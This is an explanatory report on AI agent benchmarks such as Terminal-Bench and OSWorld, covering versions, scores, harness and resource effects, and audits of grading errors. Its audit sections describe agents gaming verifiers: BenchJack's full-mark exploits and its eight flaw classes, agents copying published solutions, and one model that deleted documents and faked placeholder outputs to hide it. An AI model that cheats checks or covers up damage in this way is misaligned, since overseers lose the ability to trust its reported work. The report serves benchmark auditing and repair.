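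Agents were improving, and users had found faulty tasks. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) gives the example of a task that asked the agent to download a YouTube video. YouTube kept changing its defences against automated visitors, so a solution that worked one day might fail the next. For version 2.0, people and language models checked every task. The release also included Harbor, the software that runs the tests. *Terminal-Bench* (Merrill, Shaw and colleagues, 2026), the conference paper on this version, reports that the best agents scored under 65%. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) counts 16 categories of task and three levels of difficulty.

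Even these tasks needed repairs, and in May 2026 Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 and released the result as version 2.1. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* compares the scores of 14 pairings of model and harness before and after the repairs. Twelve scored higher on 2.1, and the average gain across all 14 was 4.8 points. The largest gain was 12.1 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. The models were the same, so the gains came from the repairs and from chance.

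After the repairs, each task had been solved by at least one agent, and the leading scores were close together. Version 3.0 therefore used a new set of harder and more varied tasks. *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Shaw, 2026) lists tasks in finance, accounting, engineering and mathematics as well as coding. Depending on the task, the agent may have to produce a formal proof, a database snapshot, a design for a machine part or a musical score.

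The new tasks separated the models better. The Terminal-Bench team points out that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were 4.9 points apart on version 2.1 and 12.7 points apart on 3.0. The team also moved the tests into a second container. When the agent stops, the system copies its finished files there and tests them, which makes it harder for the agent to tamper with the grading.

A month later the team removed eight tasks to make version 4.0. All the current models solved two of them on every try, and models refused to do another two. Solutions to two more had become public, and the last two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. The Terminal-Bench team reports that 19 other tasks were repaired, while Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* puts the number at 20. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely reach.

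### Rerun, regrade, reuse

The step from 3.0 to 4.0 added no new tasks, so the new number may seem too large. The team explains that it now numbers releases by what testers have to do with their old results. Each version has three figures, as in 4.0.0:

- A change in the first figure means "rerun". Something on the agent's side has changed, such as the tasks, instructions, tools or time limits, and testers have to run the agents again.
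- A change in the second means "regrade". Only the verifier has changed, so testers can apply the new tests to the agents' saved work.
- A change in the third means "reuse". The changes are minor, for example to the documentation, and the old scores stand.

Version 2.1 predates this rule. It changed instructions and computing resources as well as tests, so under the current system it would have received a new major version number. Version 4.1, which was in use by November 2026, should differ from 4.0 only in its verifiers and minor details. The results that Snorkel AI lists are consistent with this. Claude Opus 5.5 moved from 64.8% on 4.0 to 65.8% on 4.1, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 61.8% to 63.9%.

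Larger changes make the scores impossible to compare. Five models have results on three versions, each with the same harness throughout (Claude Code for Anthropic's models, Codex for OpenAI's):

| Model | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | 17.3% |
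| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% | 12.4% |

A chart that joined scores from different Terminal-Bench versions would show Fable 5 losing 50 points in a month and then regaining almost 11 from 3.0 to 4.0. A fixed correction would not make the scores comparable, because Sonnet 5 lost two points between the same two versions.

The removal of eight tasks does not fully explain Fable 5's gain. Its 33.8% on version 3.0 is equivalent to solving 25 of 74 tasks. If it had failed all eight of the tasks that the team later removed, the same 25 successes out of 66 would give

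25 / 66 ≈ 37.9%

Fable 5 scored 44.5%, so at least 6.6 points must have come from the repairs, the extra time or chance. The published margin on its score is ±3.8 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 6.6 points. The removals could account for all of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain, from 34.4% to 37.3%.

### The latest scores

The Terminal-Bench team produced the first results for 4.0 itself, with grants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai, SpaceX AI and the Laude Institute. Four of the five funders have models in the test. Outside teams can also submit runs. Snorkel AI, which also sponsors the benchmark, publishes a table that names each harness but not who ran it.

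| Model | Harness | Score on 4.0 | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 64.8% ± 3.1 | leaderboard entry, tester not named |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Code | 61.8% ± 2.9 | leaderboard entry, tester not named |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | not given | 60.9% | listed by Snorkel AI, tester not named |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 58.2% ± 2.8 | leaderboard entry, tester not named |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Codex | 58.2% ± 3.1 | leaderboard entry, tester not named |
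| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 57.9% ± 3.8 | leaderboard entry, tester not named |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 53.9% ± 3.2 | Terminal-Bench team |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | not given | 50.3% | reported at OpenAI's launch, tester not named |

The figure for GPT-6.1 Terra comes from Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold*, which mostly repeats OpenAI's claims, so OpenAI probably ran the test. GPT-5.6 Terra, the previous model, scored 21.5%.

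Results on a single version do give a usable trend. Claude Opus 4.8, released in late May 2026, scored 23.6% on version 4.0, and Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September, scored 64.8%. Both used Claude Code. Some of the gain could come from training on the tasks, which are public. The site marks its data with a string of text that asks developers to exclude it from training, but this works only if they comply. Leaked answers are less likely to explain the first half of the rise, because Fable 5 scored 44.5% and was released in June, a month before the finished tasks.

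The cost of a run also matters for misuse, since it limits how many times an attacker can try. GPT-6.1 Sol got the same score as GPT-6 Astra, but running the whole evaluation cost about $600 with Sol, compared with $3,300 with Astra.

By November the highest score on 4.1 was 71.2%, which GitHub (2026) reports for Copilot Fusion Max, a system that chooses and coordinates several models for each task. It scored 5.4 points higher than Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, at less than half the cost of Opus 5.5. GitHub cites the public leaderboard for the result but doesn't say who ran the test.

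### Model and harness

Copilot Fusion's lead raises the question of how much of a score belongs to the model. The 14 pairings on Snorkel AI's page help to answer it, because they consist of seven models, each tested in its developer's own harness and in the plain Terminus 2. These are the results on version 2.1:

| Model | Developer's harness | Terminus 2 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
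| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.1% | 36.9% | +29.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.3% | 54.8% | +22.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 79.1% | 68.5% | +10.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.5% | 51.5% | +7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.1% | 63.8% | +6.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.9% | 54.2% | +2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.1% | 70.7% | −3.6 |

OpenAI's models gain far more from their own harness than other developers' models gain from theirs. The choice of harness changes GPT-5.4 mini's score by almost 34 points, the gap between the weakest and strongest models on Terminus 2. Anyone who tested it only in the plain harness would badly underestimate what it can do.

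The smaller differences may be noise. On version 2.0, Opus 4.6 scored 4.9 points higher in Terminus 2 than in Claude Code, the reverse of the result above. Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's harness has three different scores on version 2.1: 70.7% on the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard, 67.1% in Snorkel AI's comparison and 65.8% in Snorkel AI's own ranking.

The large differences may arise because a developer's harness has better tools, or because it lets the model think for longer. Epoch AI warns that some harnesses set or adjust how much reasoning a model does, in ways that testers can neither see nor correct. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* predicts that elaborate harnesses will matter less as models improve. Copilot Fusion's result suggests that this had not happened by late 2026, although its lead comes at least partly from combining models.

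### Terminal-Bench-Science

Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 uses the same format for research work. Scientists contributed its 70 tasks from their own projects: 19 in the life sciences, 17 in the physical sciences, 17 in mathematics, 9 in engineering and 8 in the Earth sciences. In one task, the agent tracks cell divisions in a time-lapse video. The tests check a concrete product, such as an analysis, a simulation or a proof.

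Each model had three tries at every task. Claude Opus 5 came first with 30.0%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 22.4% and Claude Fable 5 with 21.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 10.5%, and every other model scored below 10%.

These scores are low partly because of how the team chose the tasks. Contributors proposed 920, and reviewers accepted only those that were checkable, scientifically sound and not already easy for the best current systems. A benchmark built this way will start with low scores however good the agents are, so the 30% does not mean that agents can do about a third of scientific computing.

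Snorkel AI now lists GPT-6 Astra at 68.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 63.3%, but doesn't say which version of the benchmark was used. If these models were tested on the same 70 tasks as the previous generation, the best score has more than doubled.

### Shared skills and missing consequences

Terminal-Bench tasks overlap with the work of system administrators and, to some extent, of attackers. The first version included tasks on configuring networks and dealing with security flaws. The task list for 3.0 includes `live-database-cutover`, `payments-pipeline-fix`, `memcached-backdoor` and `uefi-bootkit`. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a bootkit is malicious software that loads before the operating system does. The task names don't show whether the agent has to build, find or remove the backdoor and bootkit.

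An agent repairing a server as an administrator would needs many of the same skills as an intruder who has already broken in and wants to find passwords and reach other machines. Both have to explore an unfamiliar machine, work out how its programs fit together, write scripts and recover when a command fails.

The score can understate this skill, because a task that a model refuses counts as unsolved. The team found that the two main kinds of error left in version 4.0 were refusals and replies that exceeded the length limit. Someone who removed a model's safeguards would get the ability without the refusals. The team dropped two refused tasks, which makes the benchmark a cleaner test of ability but removes some of the little evidence it gave about safeguards.

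A middling score doesn't mean that a model is safe, either. GPT-6.1 Terra fails about half the tasks in 4.0, yet OpenAI says the model meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Developers evidently can't tell from a general test of terminal work whether a model has reached it.

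The tasks also leave out most of what makes administration risky, because their servers have no users. If an administrator restarts a database at noon on a real server, colleagues lose their work. Version 3.0 introduced tasks with several connected containers, so an agent may have to manage a small network, but no one depends on that network for their job. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a rival benchmark, argues more broadly that such tasks often differ from developers' everyday work.

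Mistakes in a test don't last either, because each run starts on a fresh machine. The separate verifier receives only the files that the task asks for, so unless these include an image of the whole machine, the tests cannot detect whether the agent deleted a log or left a password in a public folder.

The launch post recommended containers partly because agents were unreliable, but the containers don't fully isolate agents from the internet. Some tasks, such as the YouTube download, have involved internet access from the start, and the team describes version 3.0 as an open-internet benchmark. It tells the agents not to look for solutions online and calls this instruction "surprisingly effective", but doesn't report how often agents disobey.

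## Audits of how the benchmarks score agents

A verifier can reject correct work or accept work that the agent never did, and most audits measure only one of these errors.

### Correct work scored as failure

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checked whether agents had really failed in 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Fifty-seven of the runs came from OSWorld-Verified, so those runs postdate the benchmark's major repair in 2025. The others came from three web benchmarks and from WorkArena, which tests office workflows.

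Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, separately read every run, including the screenshots. They judged whether the agent had failed, the checker had rejected correct work, the task was broken, or the evidence was unclear. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers. These included all 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure. The researchers accepted the models' shared verdict for the 46 runs that people did not label.

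| Benchmark | Runs | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The 95% interval for the overall figure runs from 10.4% to 22.0%. The rates for single benchmarks are much less certain. For example, if 5% of WorkArena's failure verdicts were wrong, a sample of 24 would still have more than a 25% chance of containing no errors.

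One of the broken OSWorld tasks depends on the machine's battery percentage. Linux keeps this in a system folder that was empty on the benchmark's virtual machine, so no agent could do the task. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and then a CAPTCHA from another. In one WebArena error, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the checker rejected its answer.

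The labels are uncertain. On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, one group of people marked 20.2% of the verdicts as wrong, the other group marked 13.5%, and Claude Sonnet marked 7.7%. The two models found 14 and 10 cases of rejected correct work with screenshots, but only 8 and 6 without them. A benchmark that publishes only text logs may therefore look more accurate than it is.

Most of the failures were still genuine. In 36 of these 122 failures, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked the same button 27 times without the screen changing.

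### The repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0

Users filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 within months of its release, even though the checks before release had included attempts to cheat. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit that followed and led to version 2.1.

The audit used three agents. One collected evidence about each task, including past runs and users' complaints. Another named the defect and drafted a repair. The last ran the reference solution and challenged the diagnosis. The benchmark's maintainers made the final decisions and repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. The defects fell into three groups, and some tasks had more than one:

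- In 57% of the repaired tasks, the instruction and the tests disagreed. One task asked the agent to speed up a database query, and its tests required the database file to stay identical to the last byte, which the instruction never mentioned. The repair added the requirement to the instruction.
- In 43%, something outside the task had changed since release, such as a software package or a website.
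- In 29%, the machine or the time limit was too small. Contributors had set the limits from their own experience, and sometimes even the reference solution ran out of memory or disk space. The repaired tasks allow at least one and a half times what the reference solution and the tests need.

The agents could not have done this alone. Against the final list of repairs, their precision was 57.1% and their recall 71.4%, equivalent to finding 20 of the 28 faulty tasks and wrongly flagging 15 others. The comparison favors the agents, because their reports helped to produce the list.

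Buchanan and colleagues then tested 19 agents on both versions. Individual scores moved by up to 12 points, but the order of the agents hardly changed. The rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order, and no agent moved by more than three places. The best-fitting line through the results was

score on 2.1 ≈ 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0

so an agent with 60% on the old version could expect about 64.5% on the new one. Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change on the repaired tasks. Agents had passed these five at most 15% of the time, and passed them more than half the time once the tests accepted valid solutions. On some other tasks the pass rate fell, because the old tests had accepted work that did not meet the task's requirements.

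A company could mostly have relied on version 2.0 to choose between two agents, unless their scores were close. But version 2.0 was too inaccurate for a safety rule that takes effect at a fixed score, since a 12-point error might easily put an agent on the wrong side of that score.

### Full marks without doing the task

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the opposite error. Its tool, BenchJack, has a coding agent read a benchmark's code, find places where the verifier relies on something an agent can influence, and build a program that gets the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The program must run through the benchmark's normal entry point and may use only the information and actions available to an agent during a run.

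BenchJack produced working exploits for all ten benchmarks tested, including OSWorld and Terminal-Bench. The exploits earned nearly full marks on nine of them. On the tenth, AgentBench, which is a collection of quite different tests, they worked on a large share of the tasks.

The tool reported 219 separate flaws, which the researchers sort into eight classes:

- the agent and the verifier share an environment, so the agent can affect its own grading;
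- the answers are somewhere the agent can reach;
- the verifier executes material that the agent submitted;
- text in the agent's work can sway a judging model;
- the check for a matching answer is too loose;
- the scoring rules have logical gaps;
- the verifier trusts a report that the agent could have altered;
- the agent has more permissions than it needs.

Most flaws affected either one task or every task in the benchmark, and one flaw that affects every task is enough for full marks. The near-perfect scores therefore don't mean that the designers wrote every task carelessly. The main weakness in Terminal-Bench was the shared environment, and in OSWorld it was reliance on information the agent could influence.

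Some benchmarks were much easier to repair than others. One round of patches almost always stopped the original exploits, but BenchJack then found new ways to cheat on most of the tasks in several benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench. After three rounds, it could no longer find an exploit in OSWorld. That is good evidence of improvement, although another tool or a stronger model might still find one.

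Wang and colleagues conclude that patches can't fix a design in which the agent and the verifier share an environment. Terminal-Bench has run the two in separate environments since version 3.0.

### What agents actually exploit

BenchJack measures what a determined attacker could do after studying a benchmark's code. An agent in an ordinary run sees much less and may not try to cheat. Saxena, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026) came closer to ordinary conditions by giving leading models only the task description. The models could cheat on 323 (16%) of 1,968 tasks from five terminal benchmarks.

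Measuring how often agents actually cheat requires reading their runs. Stein, Brown and colleagues built a tool, described in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, that groups similar runs and has an agent search them for violations. They applied it to CyBench, a set of hacking exercises in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. They found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%), about four times as many as earlier audits had suggested. In one of those audits, NIST identified three cases in which GPT-5 solved an exercise by finding a published solution online, and one in which o3, an older OpenAI model, did the same.

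Some models have cheated far more often. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the saved history of the projects it was repairing. A cheating rate measured on one benchmark therefore can't be applied to another.

Sometimes the submitter is responsible, and Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* uses the word "cheating" only for these cases. One submitter had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent. Another had uploaded the tests with its agent, which the company said was an accident.

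In the most prominent case, which is disputed, an agent called ForgeCode led the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard in March 2026 with 81.8%. Stein and colleagues examined 364 of its runs and found that a file of notes for the agent contained the exact answers to two tasks. When they replaced every run that mentioned the file with results from the next-best entry using the same model, ForgeCode's score fell to 71.7%, which would have put it in 14th place. The drop probably overstates the file's effect, because some of the replaced runs may have passed without using answers from the file.

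Stein and colleagues say that the developer covertly supplied the answers, although the complete files are not public. Terminal-Bench instead reports that the agent downloaded solutions from the internet while writing the file. It rescored those runs to zero. The original score was too high under both accounts, but only the first involves a deliberate act by the developer.

An agent can also try to cheat and fail. *Tmax* (2026), a report on training small models for terminal work, describes two clear attempts by its own model, both of which scored zero. In one, the model accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand. The verifier correctly failed the run, but an agent that destroys documents and covers it up gets the same zero as one that simply gets stuck.

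Two newer tests plant opportunities to cheat and measure how often agents take them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) leaves solutions or tests within the agent's reach in the Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks. *CheatBench* (2026) covers ten categories of task and finds that cheating is common among current agents. It warns that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities it was given.

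Another public collection, hosted by Harbor, contains 1,000 labelled Terminal-Bench runs for testing judges that detect cheating. Only 154 of the runs are clean. The collection includes many examples of cheating by design, so it doesn't indicate how often agents normally cheat.

### Leaked and memorised answers

A model may have seen a task or its solution in training. If it passes from memory, its trajectory can look like ordinary competence, so an auditor who reads the trajectory may find nothing wrong.

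An agent can also find an answer during the run, which Dong and colleagues call search-time contamination. This is easier to detect because the trajectory normally records the search. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that all four agent benchmarks its developer used leaked answers, through either a project's saved history or web search. The developer removed the histories before testing its own models, and a judging model and human reviewers found no significant cheating in the runs. These precautions did not address answers the models might already have memorised.

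Benchmarks on closed websites can block outside access. Looking things up is part of the skill that open-web benchmarks test, so Dong and colleagues recommend dating the tasks and logging the sources that an agent reads. Answers can also leak when a company tests agents on private tasks. They may be in the document index that the agent searches, or the company may later train a model on the logs of old tests.

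A pass can still be meaningful when the agent looked something up. Administrators properly search for known repairs as part of their job, and an intruder who finds a published attack on an outdated server has an attack that works. But an agent that downloads the solution to a particular exercise has shown only that it can find that solution, and it might not be able to break into a system nobody has written about.

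### Correcting an OSWorld score

Suppose an agent has a reported score of 80% on OSWorld. It failed 20% of the tasks, and the audit found that 14.0% of failures (8 of 57) were correct work. The correction is

20 × 0.14 = 2.8 points

which gives 82.8%. The audit's small sample makes this imprecise. Applying to the 8 cases the same interval method that Dong and colleagues used gives a range of about 7% to 25%, or 1.5 to 5 points. Broken tasks need a different correction, because the agent didn't complete them. At the audited rate they would make up 0.7% of all tasks, and removing them from the total would raise the score slightly further, to about 83.4%.

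This correction can only raise the score, since the audit looked only at failures. If a share f of the agent's passes are false positives, the corrected score (leaving out the broken tasks) becomes

80 × (1 − f) + 2.8

At f = 3.5%, the two errors cancel out and the true score equals the reported 80%. If more than 3.5% of the passes are false, the reported score is too high. This audit does not provide a value of f for OSWorld. The 3.4% that Stein and colleagues measured on CyBench would cancel almost the whole correction, but agents may cheat less on ordinary office tasks like OSWorld's.

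The 14% may not apply to newer agents either. The OSWorld sample came from only three agents, whose runs were public by July 2026. As agents improve, they have fewer real failures, but a faulty checker may keep rejecting their correct work. For example, if an older agent scores 40% and 14% of its failures are false negatives, those errors lower its score by 8.4 points. If a newer agent with a reported score of 80% loses the same 8.4 points to the same checkers, false negatives make up 42% of its failures, and correcting for them alone would raise its score to 88.4%.

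That is an extreme case, and further repairs would reduce the error. But Buchanan and colleagues note that better models can find valid solutions the designers never expected, so an outdated checker may reject more correct work. To correct a particular agent's score, someone would have to read a sample of that agent's passes and failures.

### Checking tests that change during a run

Mistakes are harder to trace when the test itself changes as the agent works. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, study tasks in which a record changes after the agent has read it. In an insurance task, the agent has to approve

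min(amount claimed − deductible, current limit)

If a customer claims $900 with a $100 deductible and the limit drops from $1,000 to $600 during the run, the correct payment falls from $800 to $600. An agent that pays $800 may not have checked the current limit. But the benchmark may also have changed the limit too late, or the grader may have used the wrong value.

EnvOS therefore tests each task before any model attempts it. A scripted agent that follows the right route must pass, one that lacks the necessary behaviour must fail, and the grader must reject deliberately damaged records. After each real run, separate code reconstructs the verdict from the saved evidence. A run does not count as an ordinary agent failure if the change did not work as planned or the model never received what it was supposed to see.

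The researchers tested these checks on corrupted records of runs. The system accepted none of the 26 corrupted records that its testers had designed from the written rules alone. It caught 25 of 39 corruptions from an outside generator and missed 14, while simple checks of the logs caught 4. The same team wrote both the original grader and the code that rechecks it, so the two could share a mistaken assumption.

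An agent's score can depend heavily on what the agent sees. In a clinic-booking task, the location of an appointment changed without notice. Without further information, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 runs. It succeeded in 2 of 16 when a message reminded it to check, and in 15 of 16 when the confirmation page showed the new location. On the insurance task, Opus 5 succeeded every time without help, while Claude Sonnet 5 went from 1 success in 10 to 9 in 10 when it saw the current policy again.

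The insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at approval, but the clinic instructions had no similar warning. So Opus 5's zero on the clinic task shows that the agent relied on information it had already read, not that it ignored an instruction or can't book appointments. Doing so could cause accidents in an office where other people edit the same records.

### Repair, versions and adversarial review

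Terminal-Bench responded to the cheating by requiring a trajectory for every passing run and having a judging model read them all. A run that exploits a loophole scores zero, and Terminal-Bench removes submissions from the leaderboard if the developer cheated. The judge doesn't review failed runs, so this process can catch runs wrongly scored as passes but not those wrongly scored as failures.

Benchmarks also need continued repairs after release. Of the 28 faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, 12 worked at release and broke later. Buchanan and colleagues argue for numbered releases with a public record of every change, and later versions of Terminal-Bench largely follow this practice.

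Many errors could be caught earlier. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026), a Terminal-Bench reviewer argues that most people write tasks the way they write prompts, with hints and detailed steps to help the model succeed. He wants tasks to be adversarial, difficult and legible, with a hard goal stated briefly and a reliable way to check the result. The common faults he lists include instructions written by a model, reference solutions that depend on knowledge the agent can't have, and difficulty that comes only from a fussy output format.

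Bercovich gives an example of tests that check the wrong thing. One task asked for file permissions that let only certain people perform certain operations. Some tests checked this by trying the operations. Others inspected the permission settings directly and might have rejected a different arrangement that worked equally well. He also recommends asking an agent to cheat on each task before release, and reading failed runs to find out whether the task was hard or unfair.

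Bercovich disagrees with Wang and colleagues, the BenchJack researchers, about permissions. They count unnecessary administrator rights as a flaw because such rights make cheating easier. He prefers to give agents unrestricted access, because an agent that struggles with permissions is failing for an uninteresting reason. His approach is reasonable for a pure test of ability, especially if the tests that score the agent run in a separate container. But a benchmark that gives agents unrestricted access can't show whether they respect limits on it.

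Stricter tests can also introduce new errors. The unstated rule about the database file in Terminal-Bench 2.0 would have stopped an agent from tampering with the data, but it also failed agents that had followed the instruction. Saxena and colleagues try to limit both cheating and wrongful failures with a loop of three agents. A "hacker" looks for a way to pass without doing the task, a "fixer" changes the verifier to block it, and a "solver" checks the change. Dong and colleagues similarly conclude that a checker should test exactly what the task asks for, and that designers should try it on both correct and incorrect work.

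### Which error matters more for safety

For misuse, false negatives are the more dangerous error because they make an agent look less capable than it is. Suppose a developer adds safeguards once a model can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and a new model scores 47%. If 14% of its recorded failures were really successes, its true score is about 54%, and the developer would release it without the safeguards its own rule required. A false positive in the same test would usually lead to unnecessary precautions, which cost money and delay useful work but don't give anyone access to a dangerous model.

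For accidents, by contrast, false positives are worse than false negatives. Someone deciding whether to let an agent run the payroll needs to know how often it actually finishes the job. False positives make the agent look more reliable than it is, while false negatives only make the employer more cautious.

A false positive caused by cheating also matters because it shows that the agent will sometimes bypass a check. NIST warns that more capable models may become better at finding new ways to cheat. Leaderboard maintainers can rescore such a run as zero, but safety evaluators should keep it as evidence of how the agent behaves.

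## Experiments that change the harness or the budget

Even when a verifier grades every run correctly, the score depends on the test conditions. To measure the effect of one condition, researchers change it, keep the model and tasks fixed, and run the test again. Leaderboard comparisons can't isolate that effect because two entries usually differ in several ways at once. For example, GPT-5.4 does much better in Codex than in Terminus 2. This might be because Codex has better tools, or only because Codex is faster and more runs finish within the time limit.

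### More time on Terminal-Bench

Buchanan and colleagues tested whether speed explained the gap by raising the time limits to as much as 32 times their original length. Agents could still stop whenever they considered a task done. With the longer limits, the gap almost closed for GPT-5.4, from about 20 points, and shrank from about 30 points to 5 for GPT-5.4 mini. The testers had requested the same level of reasoning in both harnesses, so that setting is unlikely to have caused the gap. Terminus 2 had mostly slowed the models down, and with enough time they could solve nearly as many tasks in it as in the other harness.

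At the original time limits, more than half of all failed runs had run out of time. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Gemini CLI, Google's harness, although the two ran different models. These figures exclude runs that broke down for technical reasons, about 27% of the raw total. The tests still graded whatever a timed-out agent left, and 11.8% of timed-out runs passed because the work was already done.

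At 32 times the original time limit, few timeouts remained except among the small Qwen 3.5 models, yet every agent still had tasks it never solved. Small models such as Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B solved many more tasks as the limit rose, but they levelled off below the larger models. Their original scores were low partly because they were slow and partly because some tasks were too hard for them.

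### Memory and processing power

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a similar experiment on the machine running the tasks. Anthropic had noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors. Its system shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the task's specified memory, while the leaderboard's provider allowed brief overruns.

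Anthropic then ran one Claude model in one harness on the same tasks under six settings, from strict limits to no limits at all:

| Resources allowed | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as specified | 5.8% | baseline |
| Up to three times as much | 2.1% | no clear change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | about 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

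As resources increased to three times the specified amount, fewer containers crashed, but the score barely changed because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the extra resources must have helped agents solve tasks as well as preventing crashes.

In the task `bn-fit-modify`, the memory limit determines which approach succeeds. The task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some AI models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others program the mathematics from scratch and need little memory.

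The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software bugs. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but has not rigorously tested other companies' models. It has also seen pass rates change with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when they are busy, though it has not measured this. It advises readers to distrust leads of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their conditions.

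Terminal-Bench adopted this method for version 4.0. The team ran the tasks with far more resources than they needed, then chose settings that did not affect the scores, including the eight-hour limit. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or exceeded the maximum length of a reply. It used 21.6 billion tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Terminal-Bench reports that the team had not switched on a setting that allows longer replies, so Sonnet 5's score of 12.4% may be too low.

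### Steps, batches and tokens on OSWorld 2.0

Desktop benchmarks often limit steps (the number of replies from the model) instead of time. *OSWorld 2.0* compares two Claude models with and without batching, at a limit of 500 steps:

| Model | Actions per step | Steps per task | Actions per task | Binary completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | several | 103 | 482 | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | one | 191 | 191 | 18.5% |
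| Claude Opus 4.7 | several | 161 | 597 | 18.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | one | 318 | 318 | 13.9% |

With batching, Opus 4.8 took two and a half times as many actions in about half as many steps, so the 500-step limit allowed far more work with batching than without it. Opus 4.8 completed only about two more of the 108 tasks with batching, and Opus 4.7 about five more, which is weak evidence that batching helps agents finish. The reduction in steps is much clearer, and it matters because every step adds a delay in which the screen can change.

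GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of tasks whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps. Even at the highest limit, it used only 95 steps on average, which fits the finding that it often stopped too early.

Higher completion rates also took disproportionately more tokens. GPT-5.5 reached its 14% with about 37,000 tokens per task, or roughly 2,600 for each percentage point. Opus 4.7 needed about 150,000 tokens to reach 18.2%, and Opus 4.8 about 225,000 to reach 20.5%. *OSWorld 2.0* estimates that each further point took 25,000 to 30,000 tokens, about ten times as many as the earlier ones. This is not a controlled comparison because it spans three models, and some of the increase may only mean that Anthropic's models write more.

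Prices per token also differ between companies, so the cost in dollars rises less evenly. Dividing the cost of the batched runs by the number of completed tasks gives

- GPT-5.5: $25.50 / 0.130 ≈ $196 per completed task
- Claude Opus 4.7: $33.60 / 0.182 ≈ $185
- Claude Opus 4.8: $72.40 / 0.206 ≈ $351

Opus 4.7 completed more tasks than GPT-5.5 at a slightly lower cost per task. Only Opus 4.8 was much more expensive. It cost more than twice as much as Opus 4.7 and completed two or three more tasks.

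### A new harness for existing models

The largest gains came from a new harness. *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) tested eight existing models, without retraining them, on the 82 OSWorld 2.0 tasks that don't need the internet.

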